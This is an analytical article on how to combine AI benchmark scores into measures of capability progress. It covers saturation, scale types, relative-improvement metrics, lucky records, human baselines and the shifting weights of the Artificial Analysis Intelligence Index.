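# Summary statistics for measuring AI capability progress across benchmarks

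## What a measure of progress across benchmarks has to do

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare artificial intelligence (AI) models. The score is usually a percentage, such as the share of exam questions a model answers correctly or the share of software bugs it fixes. Most benchmarks stay useful for a few years at best, and some for only months, so measuring how fast AI has improved over a longer period requires combining results from many of them.

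The simplest way to measure progress across benchmarks is to average the scores. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, instead estimates a single score for each model, called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own, reports a time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes on about half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Other researchers express each new record as a share of the total gain on its benchmark, or convert gains into years of progress or into money.

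Each method produces a line on a chart, and people read its slope as the speed of AI progress. This reading is sound only if a gain of a given size means the same thing at the bottom of the chart as at the top.

### Floors and ceilings

A benchmark shows little or no progress between two models that both score near 0% or both score near 100%, even if one is much more capable. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each. GPT and GPT-2, two early language models from OpenAI, would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much more capable. OpenAI's later models o1 and o3 would both score close to 100% on WinoGrande, an older test of everyday reasoning.

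A benchmark's floor, the score a model can get without any skill, is often above zero. A model that picks at random among four options gets 25% of the questions right. Random guessing gets 50% on a two-class task when the classes are the same size (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022, *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*). When the sizes differ, the floor depends on the dataset. If 90% of the items belong to one class, a program that always names that class scores 90%. The usual correction subtracts the guessing rate *g* from the score *s* and divides by the gap between guessing and a perfect score, giving (*s* − *g*)/(1 − *g*). A model that scores 40% on four-option questions has therefore covered a fifth of that gap.

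The ceiling is often below 100% because benchmark makers get some of the answers wrong. If 3% of the answer key is wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores about 97%. People who know the subject have to check a benchmark manually to find its real floor and ceiling. Ott and colleagues found no such checks for the vast majority of the benchmarks they surveyed.

A benchmark is saturated when the top models score so close to its ceiling that it no longer separates them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) require that the leading models' scores be both statistically indistinguishable and near the ceiling. If the scores are indistinguishable but not near the ceiling, they call it stagnation, which a better kind of model may still end. For each of 60 text benchmarks, they compared the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the standard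 error of that gap. On 29, the gap was smaller than about 0.6 standard errors, which they class as high or very high saturation.

That count depends on how Akhtar and colleagues compute their index. They use the best score so far as their estimate of the ceiling, so, as they acknowledge, the index can also be high when the top five models all score around 30%. They also compute the standard error as if each benchmark had only the square root of its real number of questions, to keep a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results. For a benchmark of 400 questions on which the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 88%, the index is 0.96 out of 1 ("very high") with the square root and 0.44 ("moderate") with all 400 questions. In their own sensitivity test, switching between these two settings barely changes the ranking of the 60 benchmarks, but only 18% of the benchmarks keep their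 category. It is safe to conclude that the leaders are hard to tell apart on many benchmarks in current use, though the exact share depends on the error model.

### Why the record on one benchmark does not continue on the next

When a benchmark saturates, researchers build a harder one. Ott and colleagues show this pattern in image recognition, where results on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of picture, flattened out before those on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred. Each benchmark has its own record trajectory, the series of best scores over time, and the obvious way to measure progress across benchmarks is to join these trajectories end to end.

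A hypothetical example shows why this fails. Three models, A, B and C, are released a year apart and tested on the same two benchmarks.

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 1% |
| B | 90% | 5% |
| C | 98% | 35% |

If we track the record score on Easy up to model C and then switch to Hard, the score drops from 98% to 35%, even though the model hasn't changed. Adding a constant to the Hard scores doesn't fix this, because the constant depends on which model we use to align the benchmarks. The gap between the two scores is 49 points for A, 85 for B and 63 for C, so C's adjusted score could be 84, 120 or 98. Multiplying by a constant doesn't work either. Points on Easy and points on Hard are different units, and the conversion between them changes with the model's ability.

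The new benchmark is also not a random sample of the tasks that AI might do, because its makers have looked at what current models fail at. Ott and colleagues found that fewer new language benchmarks appeared in 2020, and that these concentrated on inference and reasoning. They think this was probably because models had become more capable there. Which benchmarks exist, and how hard they are, thus depends on the models available at the time, which is called benchmark endogeneity. The essay *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* describes one way this could distort a combined measure. Evaluators want tests that separate models of similar strength, so if released models cluster at certain levels of capability, test-makers will write many tasks near those levels and few in between. Progress then looks fast where tasks are dense and slow where they are sparse. Adding more benchmarks may not fix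 this, since twenty that share a trend could amount to about three independent observations.

### Order, intervals and a true zero

In 1946 the psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens proposed a classification of scales whose terms are still standard. It rests on the idea that some changes to the numbers are harmless. Inches and centimetres represent length equally well, as *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) puts it, so a statistic is legitimate only if converting between them leaves it intact. How much the numbers can be changed without harm depends on the type of scale.

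Numbers on an ordinal scale give only order. For example, finishing places in a race show that one runner beat another, but not by how much. Any relabelling that keeps the order loses no information.

On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences between values represent equal differences in the thing measured. This remains true if every value is multiplied by the same positive constant and a second constant is added, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit.

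A ratio scale is an interval scale with a true zero, so "twice as much" is meaningful. Weight is an example, and only multiplying by a positive constant, as in converting kilograms to pounds, preserves its ratios. Temperature in Fahrenheit or Celsius is not on a ratio scale. According to XYZ Homework's textbook chapter *1.8 Levels of Measurement*, it makes no sense to call 80 degrees "twice as hot" as 40, because the zero point is arbitrary. Converted from Fahrenheit to Celsius, those temperatures become 26.7 and 4.4 degrees, and the first is six times the second.

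Different questions about AI require different amounts of this structure. Answering "Is model B better than model A?" requires only order. Answering "Is progress speeding up?" requires meaningful intervals, because it involves comparing the gap between A and B with the gap between B and C. If three models score 10, 20 and 29, the gaps are 10 and 9, so progress seems to be slowing. Squaring the scores keeps the order but gives 100, 400 and 841, with gaps of 300 and 441, so progress seems to be speeding up. If only the order is meaningful, neither conclusion is justified. Answering "Is B twice as capable as A?" also requires a true zero, a score that represents no capability at all. GPT-2 would score 0% on FrontierMath, but it plainly has some capability, so 0% on that benchmark is not a true zero.

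Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, classifies common AI quantities by type of scale. Training time, energy use and parameter count are ratio scales. Leaderboard rank is ordinal, so it shows that one model is better than another but not by how much. Perrier's only example of an interval scale is a "hypothetical" capability score from item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, holds that AI capability has no good interval scale at present, though any claim about the size or pace of progress requires one.

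Equal intervals on a percentage score represent equal numbers of questions answered, but not necessarily equal gains in capability, which most people care about more than the questions themselves. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* uses FrontierMath, which had 300 problems in its main set, as an example. A jump of 20 percentage points means 60 more problems solved. A new training method may have made the model much better at mathematics in general, or the model may have picked up one skill that happened to unlock 60 similar problems. The score is the same either way, so distinguishing between these explanations requires looking at the individual problems.

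Statisticians have disputed Stevens's scheme since he proposed it. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, complain that its modern users ignore both the original criticisms and decades of later work on data analysis. *On Measurement Scales Neither Ordinal nor Interval*, a philosophical paper, notes that psychologists, economists and medical researchers average ordinal scores all the time, though methodologists call the practice impermissible, and argues that the division between ordinal and interval scales is too coarse to guide measurement. This is a fair point about AI too. Few people would doubt that the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 was larger than the step from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. We learn more from that comparison than from a ranking, but it doesn't give us a unit of measurement. The objection supports only rough comparisons of very unequal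 gaps, and claims that progress has sped up by some modest percentage still need an interval scale.

### One set of scores, three verdicts

For models A, B and C, whether progress sped up or slowed down in the second year depends on the scale chosen for their scores.

Take the average score first. It goes from 25.5% to 47.5% to 66.5%, a rise of 22 points and then of 19. Progress slowed.

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the success rate divided by the failure rate. A score of 50% gives 0, a score of 90% gives ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20, and a score of 98% gives 3.89. Scores below 50% give negative values. The average log-odds over the two benchmarks are −2.298 for A, −0.374 for B and 1.636 for C. The average rises by 1.92 from A to B and by 2.01 from B to C, so progress sped up slightly.

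Then there is the error rate. On Easy it falls from 50% to 10% to 2%, fivefold each time, and progress is steady.

| Measure | A to B | B to C | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | +22 points | +19 points | slows |
| Average log-odds | +1.92 | +2.01 | speeds up slightly |
| Error rate on Easy | falls fivefold | falls fivefold | steady |

Each of these measures is reasonable. The gain in average points shows how many more of the tasks a model gets right. The error rate matters to anyone who has to check the output and deal with failures. Log-odds treat a doubling of the odds of success as the same size step at any starting score, and the statistical model behind the ECI uses the corresponding logistic curve. Better data would not settle which measure to use, because the example contains no measurement error. All three measures agree on the ordinal part, that C is better than B and B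 is better than A.

Floors and ceilings make the problem worse. Suppose one answer in a hundred in Easy's answer key is wrong, so that the true ceiling is 99%. The distances to the ceiling are then 49 points, 9 points and 1 point. The distance shrinks by a factor of 5.4 and then by a factor of 9, so progress that looked steady now appears to accelerate markedly. With a ceiling of 98%, model C is already perfect and the last factor is infinite. At the other end, if Easy's questions have two options each, model A scores no better than guessing, and its log-odds after the correction for guessing are minus infinity. Measures that stretch the ends of the scale therefore need accurate values for the floor and ceiling, which few benchmarks have.

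### Properties to ask for

To support claims about the pace of progress, a measure needs at least the seven properties below. The list is a synthesis, though most items have a clear source.

1. It preserves order: a model that does at least as well as another on every benchmark, and better on some, gets the higher number. Perrier makes the preservation of such relations the starting point of any measurement.
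2. Its intervals mean something, so that one unit is the same amount of improvement anywhere on the scale. Lewis demands this outright.
3. It survives the replacement of benchmarks, with old and new models on one scale even if they never took the same test. This is the problem that Ho and colleagues set out to solve.
4. It does not change when somebody splits a benchmark in two, or when a developer cuts one release into several smaller ones. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, require that redundant copies of a task or a model make no difference; the part about releases is an extension of their rule.
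5. Past values stay put when new data arrive. This one is synthesis, prompted by a difficulty that Ho and colleagues report with their own estimates.
6. It states its uncertainty. Akhtar and colleagues call for confidence intervals on leaderboards and warn against treating gains within the noise as progress.
7. A reader can interpret its unit. Ho and colleagues concede that a capability of "around 2.6" for GPT-5 means little by itself, and they suggest reading the scale in multiples of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5, or translating it into time horizons.

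The example shows why the rule about splitting matters. Suppose Hard's two halves become separate benchmarks, and every model scores the same on each half as it did on the whole. The average over the three benchmarks goes from 17.3% to 33.3% to 56.0%. It rises by 16 points and then 22.7, whereas the average over the original two rose by 22 and then 19. The split alone makes progress appear to speed up instead of slow down.

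Balduzzi and colleagues showed that plain averages break this rule, and so do Elo ratings, the chess system that turns wins and losses into a strength rating. Their remedy, Nash averaging, sets the weights through a game. One player picks a model and wants a high score, the other picks a task and wants a low one, and each task's weight is how often the second player chooses it at equilibrium. If a task is duplicated, the copies share the original's weight. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) counts it as a strength of the approach that evaluators can include every result they have without curation.

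A serious drawback is that the method can ignore whole tasks. When the game is played with the raw percentages from the example, the model-picker always takes C and the task-picker always takes Hard, so Easy gets no weight and the ratings are simply the Hard scores of 1, 5 and 35. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that a few tasks may decide the result even when there is plenty of data, and that the method offers no way to give important tasks more weight. The guarantee against copies also fails once a copy differs from the original by a little noise, according to *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025). Real benchmarks overlap in what they test but are rarely exact copies, so the guarantee is of little practical use. The rule is more useful as a check on whether the conclusion about the pace of progress changes when a benchmark is split or dropped and the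 measure is recomputed.

The same issue arises with model releases. A gain of 19 points in a year averages 19 points per release if it comes in one release and 1.9 if it comes in ten, although the level at the end of the year is the same. Lewis describes an extreme version, in which the measure only counts ranks. If a developer publishes one much stronger model, the top of the ranking moves up by one place, but if it publishes the same advance as a hundred small upgrades, the top moves up by a hundred.

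It is also hard to keep past values fixed in a measure that survives the replacement of benchmarks. Placing a new benchmark on the old scale means estimating its difficulty from the results of the models that took it, and those results are also evidence about the models, and therefore about the older benchmarks. Ho and colleagues found that estimates from fits to different amounts of data are hard to compare because the scale's zero and unit can shift. They fix both by assigning WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, but a model's position on the scale can still change when new scores come in. A statistician can prevent this by freezing old values, but then known errors stay in the series.

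## Gains counted step by step on thousands of benchmarks

Researchers often list gains on different benchmarks side by side, in percentage points. *Technical Performance*, a chapter of Stanford HAI's yearly survey of AI, reports the gains by 2024 on two benchmarks introduced in 2023. Scores rose 18.8 points on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images, and 48.9 points on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. The second gain is 2.6 times the first, but the ratio means little because a point on one benchmark isn't equivalent to a point on the other.

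Ott and colleagues tried to get around this by expressing each improvement in a benchmark's record score as a share of the total improvement on that benchmark. Their study is the fullest attempt to treat AI progress as a sequence of increments, covering 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing, with results from 2008 to mid-2021. The scores come from Papers With Code, then the largest public collection of benchmark results. Only 1,935 of the benchmarks (51%) had results from three or more dates, so nearly half have hardly any trajectory to measure.

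### A step as a share of the climb

Let *R_1*, *R_2* and so on be the successive records on a benchmark. *A*, the anchor, is the first of them and *M*, the maximum, is the last. The relative improvement of record number *i* is

*r_i* = (*R_i* − *R_(i−1)*) / (*M* − *A*), for *i* > 1.

Suppose the records are 60, 70, 78 and 80. The total gain is 20 points, so the three steps are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 of that. For error rates and other measures where lower is better, Ott and colleagues reversed the sign first. This took a lot of manual sorting, because the data listed 87 of the measures both as higher-is-better and as lower-is-better.

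The result has no unit, so steps from a translation benchmark and an image benchmark can be plotted on the same chart. Ott and colleagues drew maps with one row per task and a coloured mark for each gain. In language processing, the relative gains were modest until 2018, and large gains clustered slightly in 2018 and 2019. The researchers suggest that language models may have improved sharply while the benchmarks still had room to register higher scores. The computer vision map showed no simple pattern.

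### What the end points do to a step

The steps on each benchmark add up to 1. A benchmark where the record rose from 60% to 61% therefore contributes as much total improvement as one where it rose from 5% to 95%. Relative improvement shows when the gains on a benchmark came, but not how large they were.

It also depends on which records come first and last. The table gives the steps for the same models under four assumptions about the records.

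| Records in the data | 60 to 70 | 70 to 78 | 78 to 80 | 80 to 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 70 | 1.00 | – | – | – |
| 60, 70, 78, 80 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | – |
| 60, 70, 78, 80, 90 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| 70, 78, 80 | – | 0.80 | 0.20 | – |

The first three rows show the effect of time. When only two records exist, the step between them is always 1, however many points it covers. Each later record shrinks all the earlier steps. Recent progress therefore looks faster than it will in a few years, because newer benchmarks have had less time to add to their total. The last row shows the effect of opening the benchmark a little later, when models already score 70. The steps from 70 to 78 and from 78 to 80 then count twice as much as in the second row.

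This suggests another possible explanation for the cluster in 2018 and 2019. According to Ott and colleagues, researchers created new language benchmarks much faster from 2015 to 2018, and many more appeared in 2018 and 2019. If records usually rise fastest when a benchmark is new, many new benchmarks will produce many large relative steps soon afterwards, even if models improve at a constant rate. Language models did improve a great deal in those years, so the first explanation may well be right, but we can't tell the two apart from the map.

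The formula also gives a percentage point near the ceiling the same weight as one in the middle of the scale. On a benchmark where the record has gone from 49% to 99%, the step from 50% to 52% and the step from 97% to 99% both score 0.04, even though the first removes 4% of the remaining errors and the second removes two thirds.

### Three shapes of trajectory

Ott and colleagues also sorted the record trajectories by shape. They analysed 1,079 trajectories from 654 benchmarks with a self-organising map, a neural network that places similar curves close together. (A benchmark can have several trajectories if researchers score it in several ways.) The trajectories fell into three groups.

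| Shape | Trajectories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early saturation or stagnation | 378 | 35% |
| Stagnation followed by a burst | 241 | 22% |

Ott and colleagues use ImageNet, a large photo-classification benchmark, as their example of steady growth. Records on UCF101, which tests whether a model can recognise human actions in video, rose early and then stopped rising. On PROTEINS, a benchmark of protein structures, records stayed almost flat for years and then jumped. Ott and colleagues conclude from the variety of these curves that progress on a given task is hard to predict, with unexpected bursts and long pauses.

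I would be careful with the percentages, and not only because the groups shade into one another.

Ott and colleagues sorted only trajectories with at least five records over at least a year, which left 17% of the benchmarks. This filter excludes a benchmark that models solved in two jumps, say from 40% to 85% to 97%, even though that is about as fast as progress gets. They also rescaled every curve to run from 0 to 1 and resampled it to a common length, so a rise of two points over eight years can have the same shape as a rise of 60 points in one year.

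A flat stretch can likewise occur because models stopped improving, researchers lost interest in the benchmark, or scores reached its ceiling. Ott and colleagues distinguish these three causes, but the curve looks the same in each case. They describe their analysis as a study of benchmarking practice more than of gains in AI capability, and the clusters are best read that way.

### Who reports results, and how often

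In the example with records of 60, 70, 78 and 80, the largest step, from 60 to 70, is 0.5. If another team had reported a score of 65 in between, that step would have become two steps of 0.25, even though the models that scored 60 and 70 would be the same. In Lewis's extreme case, the total gain is a single step of 1 if it comes from one large release, or a hundred steps of 0.01 if it comes from a hundred equal upgrades. So neither the typical step nor the number of large steps shows how fast progress is.

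Adding up the steps within each calendar year largely solves this problem, because the sum depends only on the record at the start and end of the year. But it doesn't address the end points *A* and *M*. The maps by Ott and colleagues instead keep only the largest value for each task and month, so several small steps in one month leave a fainter mark than one big step.

Missing results have the opposite effect, merging several steps into one. To estimate how many records Papers With Code had missed, Ott and colleagues picked 20 datasets at random and checked a sample of 365 papers that cited them. Fourteen reported a new record that the site didn't have. Scaled up to all 7,595 papers connected with the datasets, this suggests about 291 papers with records. The site had 95, so they put its coverage at roughly a third. Because the estimate rests on only 14 papers, sampling error alone would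 allow anything from about a fifth to a half. Even at a half, many of the steps in the data are probably several steps joined together.

How often a benchmark's record improves also depends on how many people are working on it. The most popular 10% of language datasets appear in as many papers as the other 90% combined. In *Research community dynamics behind popular AI benchmarks*, Martínez-Plumed, Barredo and colleagues (2021) studied who set records on 25 popular benchmarks with about 2,000 results. Communities that spanned several institutions, mixed universities with companies and kept at a benchmark for a long time were more likely to improve the record. The European Commission's *AI research* (2021), a summary of the study, adds that the presence of a company such as Google, Microsoft or Facebook also made success more likely. A burst of progress after years of stagnation may therefore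 mean that a well-funded team has taken up the benchmark, and that the same score was achievable earlier. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues warn against extending their results beyond the benchmarks they chose, so this explanation needs checking in each case.

They also argue that the results below the record line are "an important and useful part of the activity", and that technical innovation and the use of resources should count too. A small model that matches last year's record at a tenth of the cost adds no step to the trajectory, even though it is an advance for many users.

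### Lucky records

A record is the highest of many noisy scores, so it tends to be too high. *Inventing a coin-flip classifier* (Møllersen and Holsbø, 2023) illustrates this with programs that predict 20 flips of a fair coin. A single program has a 0.02% chance of getting at least 18 flips right. With 1,000 independent programs, the chance that at least one does so is 18%. Its makers could then report 90% accuracy, even though no program can do better than 50% in the long run.

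The effect is smaller on a longer test, but it doesn't disappear. If 1,000 independent classifiers all have a true accuracy of 90% and take a test of 3,000 questions, the best score will average a little under 92%. Real models learn from much of the same data and make many of the same mistakes, which reduces the spread of their scores and therefore the error. Møllersen and Holsbø distinguish the best observed score from the score that the best model would get on new data, which is usually what people want to know. They cite researchers who built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and found that accuracy fell by around 10%, although the best models kept their order. Luck probably explains only part of that drop, since the new images may also have been harder.

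Luck alone can produce a whole trajectory of records. The benchmarks that Martínez-Plumed and colleagues studied averaged about 80 results each. Suppose 80 equally good models take a test one after another, with no ties. The second model has a one-in-two chance of setting a record, the third one in three, and so on. Counting the first score, the expected number of records is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/80, or about 5. Ott and colleagues required 5 records to include a trajectory in their clustering.

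About three of the five records would fall among the first ten results. If results arrive at a steady rate, the curve rises quickly and then flattens, much like the curves in the early-saturation group. On a large test, the lucky steps would add up to only a point or two. That small gain would be obvious on a chart of the raw scores, but rescaling the scores to run from 0 to 1 hides its size. It is unknown how many of the 378 trajectories in that group have this shape because of luck, but the number could be estimated from how many questions and results each benchmark has.

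### Measuring against people

A fixed reference point in place of the last record avoids some of these problems. Kiela, Thrush and colleagues use human performance in *Plotting Progress in AI* (2023), a post for the company Contextual AI. It updates their chart from 2021, which other writers had often used to show how quickly AI was advancing. For a score *X*, they compute

(*X* − human) / |start − human|,

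where "start" is the best baseline score in the paper that introduced the benchmark. The starting model gets −1 and a model that equals the human score gets 0.

Suppose people score 90 on the benchmark from the earlier example. The records of 60, 70, 78 and 80 become −1, −0.67, −0.40 and −0.33, and a later record of 90 becomes 0. The gaps between these values equal the relative improvements in the third row of the table, because the last record there is also 90, but they no longer change when a new record arrives. The total gain can also differ between benchmarks. If the records stall at 75, the curve stops at −0.5, which means models have covered half the distance from the first record to the human score.

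The starting point remains arbitrary. If the benchmark's makers had tested a stronger baseline and reported 75, the step from 80 to 90 would count as 0.67 instead of 0.33. The slope of a curve therefore depends on how good models were when the benchmark appeared and how hard its makers tried to find a strong baseline. It also depends on testing conditions. According to Contextual AI, models reached the ceiling of GLUE, a collection of language tests, within a year. They reached the ceiling of its replacement, SuperGLUE, even sooner, though it was meant to last longer. The curves for later benchmarks were slightly less steep. Contextual AI attributes this to harder tests and a new habit of testing models with few or no worked examples, so the change in slope doesn't mean that progress had slowed.

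The human score is less reliable than it looks because it depends on who is tested. If the starting score is 60, a model that scores 80 is a third of the original distance short of experts who score 90, but level with casual participants who score 80. Akhtar and colleagues leave human baselines out of their definition of saturation, partly because they are often missing or measured inconsistently. They add that a benchmark can still separate models that all score above people. The human-based scale is of little use there, because the room above 0 differs from one benchmark to the next. With a start of 60 and a ceiling of 100, the highest possible value is 0.33 if people score 90 and only 0.08 if they score 97.

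Splitting one release into several still makes each step smaller, and a point gained near the ceiling counts the same as a point gained in the middle. Human performance gives the scale a reference point that readers understand, but it doesn't make equal steps on two benchmarks equal in capability.

### The last few points

The step from 78 to 80 in the example may not be a real improvement. On a test of 1,000 questions, the standard error of the difference between two such scores is about 1.8 points if the errors are independent. The two-point gap is only 1.1 standard errors, whereas the step from 60 to 70 is 4.7. Two models that take the same test often fail on the same questions, so the true standard error is usually somewhat smaller. Comparing the models question by question would show whether the improvement is real, but a list of record scores doesn't include the results for each question.

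The saturation index of Akhtar and colleagues similarly compares the best and fifth-best scores. If the gap between them is *R* standard errors, the index is exp(−*R*²). It is 1 when the five models are tied, 0.37 when the gap is one standard error and 0.02 when it is two. On 14 of the 60 benchmarks the index was at least 0.9, so the gap was less than a third of a standard error. The latest record-holders are usually among the top five, so the latest steps on benchmarks like these are very weak evidence about capability.

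Benchmarks can saturate quickly. Akhtar and colleagues class 43% of the benchmarks from the past two years as saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. The increase with age isn't statistically significant on its own, but age was one of the two most consistent factors when they analysed all the benchmark properties together.

The other was the number of test questions, with larger tests less saturated. This follows partly from the formula, because a larger test has a smaller standard error, so the same gap in scores gives a larger *R* and a lower index. The advice to use more questions is still sound, since they make it easier to tell models apart, but the correlation doesn't show that models take longer to master a large benchmark.

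Keeping test questions private made no visible difference to saturation, nor did asking for free-form answers instead of multiple choice. The first finding rests on only eight private benchmarks, too few to rule out a real benefit. Benchmarks assembled by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, which Akhtar and colleagues treat as a sign that careful design may help.

Late steps can also mislead even when they are larger than the noise. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's findings on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. OpenAI found that many of the tasks models often failed had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, and that scores increasingly reflected whether a model had seen the relevant code in training. A model that has memorised the expected answer can pass a faulty test that a better programmer would fail, so a new record near the top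 of such a benchmark may reflect memorisation rather than greater skill.

### Record-keeping since 2021

The data of Ott and colleagues end before the release of ChatGPT and cannot simply be extended, because Papers With Code was shut down by its owner, Meta, in July 2025. The leaderboards are gone, according to *Papers with Code, retired* (2026) by Codesota, a site that presents itself as a successor, but Coursera reports that the underlying data remain public. Niels, a member of the open-source team at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, has described his work on a revival in which AI agents read the papers and build the leaderboards, and he checks the results.

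Developers' own reports have become an important source of scores. Akhtar and colleagues found 190 different benchmarks in 61 such reports from January 2022 to November 2025. A developer can choose which benchmarks to report. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) argues that the highlighted benchmarks now serve market positioning more than scientific evaluation.

This kind of selection is worse for a record trajectory than the gaps in Papers With Code. If developers publish mainly impressive scores, small gains and failures to improve are the results most likely to be missing. The trajectory will then have fewer and larger steps than the models' real progress, and when progress on a benchmark stops, developers may stop reporting it before its curve goes flat.

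## Averages over a changing set of benchmarks: the Artificial Analysis index

Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking company, runs models through a common set of benchmarks itself, so developers can't leave out poor results. It publishes a weighted average of the scores, the Intelligence Index, on a scale from 0 to 100. The index multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The weights sum to 100%, so a benchmark with a weight of 10% can contribute at most 10 points.

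The arithmetic is simple, but Artificial Analysis keeps changing the inputs. It published nine versions of the index between January and November 2026. Some changed little more than the grading, while others replaced much of the test set.

### What goes into the index

Version 5.0.1, from November 2026, combines nine benchmarks in four categories that count for 25% each.

| Category | Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
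|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Business projects with thousands of source files | 15% |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across simulated office software | 5% |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 15% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tasks at a computer's command line | 10% |
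| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific tasks at the command line | 15% |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | Physics problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Factual knowledge (10%) and not making things up (5%) | 15% |
| General | HLE-Diamond | Hard reasoning and knowledge questions | 10% |

On most of these benchmarks, the score is roughly the share of tasks that a model gets right, but some scoring rules are much stricter than others. GDP.pdf gives credit for an answer only if it meets every criterion. AutomationBench-AA gives credit for each objective a model completes, but none if the model breaks something it should have left alone. In September, Artificial Analysis reported a score of 68.5% under this rule for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. Astra completed every objective without breaking anything on only 41.6% of the workflows. Counting only those workflows would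 have lowered Astra's index by 1.3 points.

Among the questions a model did not answer correctly, the hallucination part of AA-Omniscience gives credit for those it declined to answer. A program that declined every question would get full marks on this part and 5 points on the index, so a score of zero on the index does not correspond to zero capability.

AI judges score AA-Briefcase by comparing the work of two models and checking it against a list of criteria. The company turns the results into an Elo rating *E* rather than a percentage, then converts the rating to a score with the formula (*E* − 500)/2000, setting anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. A rating of 1,500 becomes 0.5 and contributes 7.5 points to the index. Elo is a log-odds scale, on which a lead of 400 points usually means odds of ten to one in a direct comparison, so the index adds log-odds to percentages using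 a conversion that the company chose. A gain of 100 Elo points adds 0.75 points to the index, but would add 1.5 if the formula divided by 1,000.

The equal weights for the four categories are a convention too. For its separate indexes of professions such as law and accounting, Artificial Analysis weights capabilities by how often they come up in that profession, which gives the weights a meaning outside the index. Even with such weights, a benchmark's influence on the ranking also depends on how far apart the models score on it. A benchmark with a weight of 10% can separate the leading models by at most 0.2 points on the index if their scores on it are within 2 points of each other, but by 2 points if their scores are 20 points apart.

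### From version 4.1.1 to version 4.3

In August 2026 the index was at version 4.1.1. Artificial Analysis (2026) described it as a patch that improved the graders, updated the banking test and moved most models' scores by less than a point. The patch kept the weights that Artificial Analysis (2026) had set in June for version 4.1. Version 4.2 followed on 4 September and version 4.3 a few days later.

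| Benchmark | Version 4.1.1 | Version 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2 (office work) | 20% | 10% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 16% | – |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | – | 10% |
| τ³-Bench Banking (customer service) | 14% | – |
| AutomationBench-AA | – | 5% |
| AA-Briefcase | – | 15% |
| GDP.pdf | – | 10% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 12% | 10% |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 8% | 10% |
| AA-Omniscience, not making things up | 4% | 5% |
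| SciCode (scientific programming) | 8% | 10% |
| CritPt | 6% | 10% |
| GPQA Diamond | 6% | – |
| AA-LCR (long documents) | 6% | 5% |

Artificial Analysis (2026) gave sensible reasons for the changes in version 4.2. GPQA Diamond had saturated, and private test sets, which are harder for developers to game, rose to 40% of the weight, about twice their earlier share. The company had held back updates to keep the index stable while several major models came out, but decided the frontier was moving too fast to wait for version 5.

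Benchmarks new to the index made up 40% of the weight in version 4.3, and the index's makers deliberately chose harder tasks. Claude Fable 5.1, then Anthropic's leading model, had scored 91.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which contributed 14.6 points at a weight of 16%. Its score of 52.0% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 contributed 5.2 points at a weight of 10%. The benchmarks kept changing after that, and none of those in version 4.1.1 is still in version 5.0.1 in the same form.

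### Linking old scores to new ones

GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on version 4.1.1 and 53 on version 4.3, although the model had not changed. The score of Claude Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, varied even more. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* gives its score at launch in June as 64.9. The score was 60 a week later on version 4.1, 62 by 1 September, and 50 on version 4.3. If someone recorded the top score on the website every month and plotted it, AI would appear to get worse in September.

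The usual fix for a break like this is to link the two series through something that appears in both. Astra has a score on both versions, so one could either multiply every old score by 53/61 (a ratio link) or subtract 8 from it (an additive link). For a model that scored 62 on the old version, the two methods give 53.9 and 54. For a model that scored 20, they give 17.4 and 12. The methods nearly agree for scores close to Astra's, but they differ more for lower scores, where the older models are.

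Scores for other models provide a check on the link. Artificial Analysis (2026) published scores for several leading models on 1 September, three days before version 4.2 came out. *Muse Spark 1.3* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) added a score for a Meta model a day later, and Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, quoted the scores of two lower-scoring models in August.

| Model | Version 4.1.1 | Version 4.3 | Difference | Ratio |
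|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 53 | −13 | 0.80 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51 | −12 | 0.81 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 62 | 50 | −12 | 0.81 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 62 | 48 | −14 | 0.77 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61 | 53 | −8 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 47 | −14 | 0.77 |
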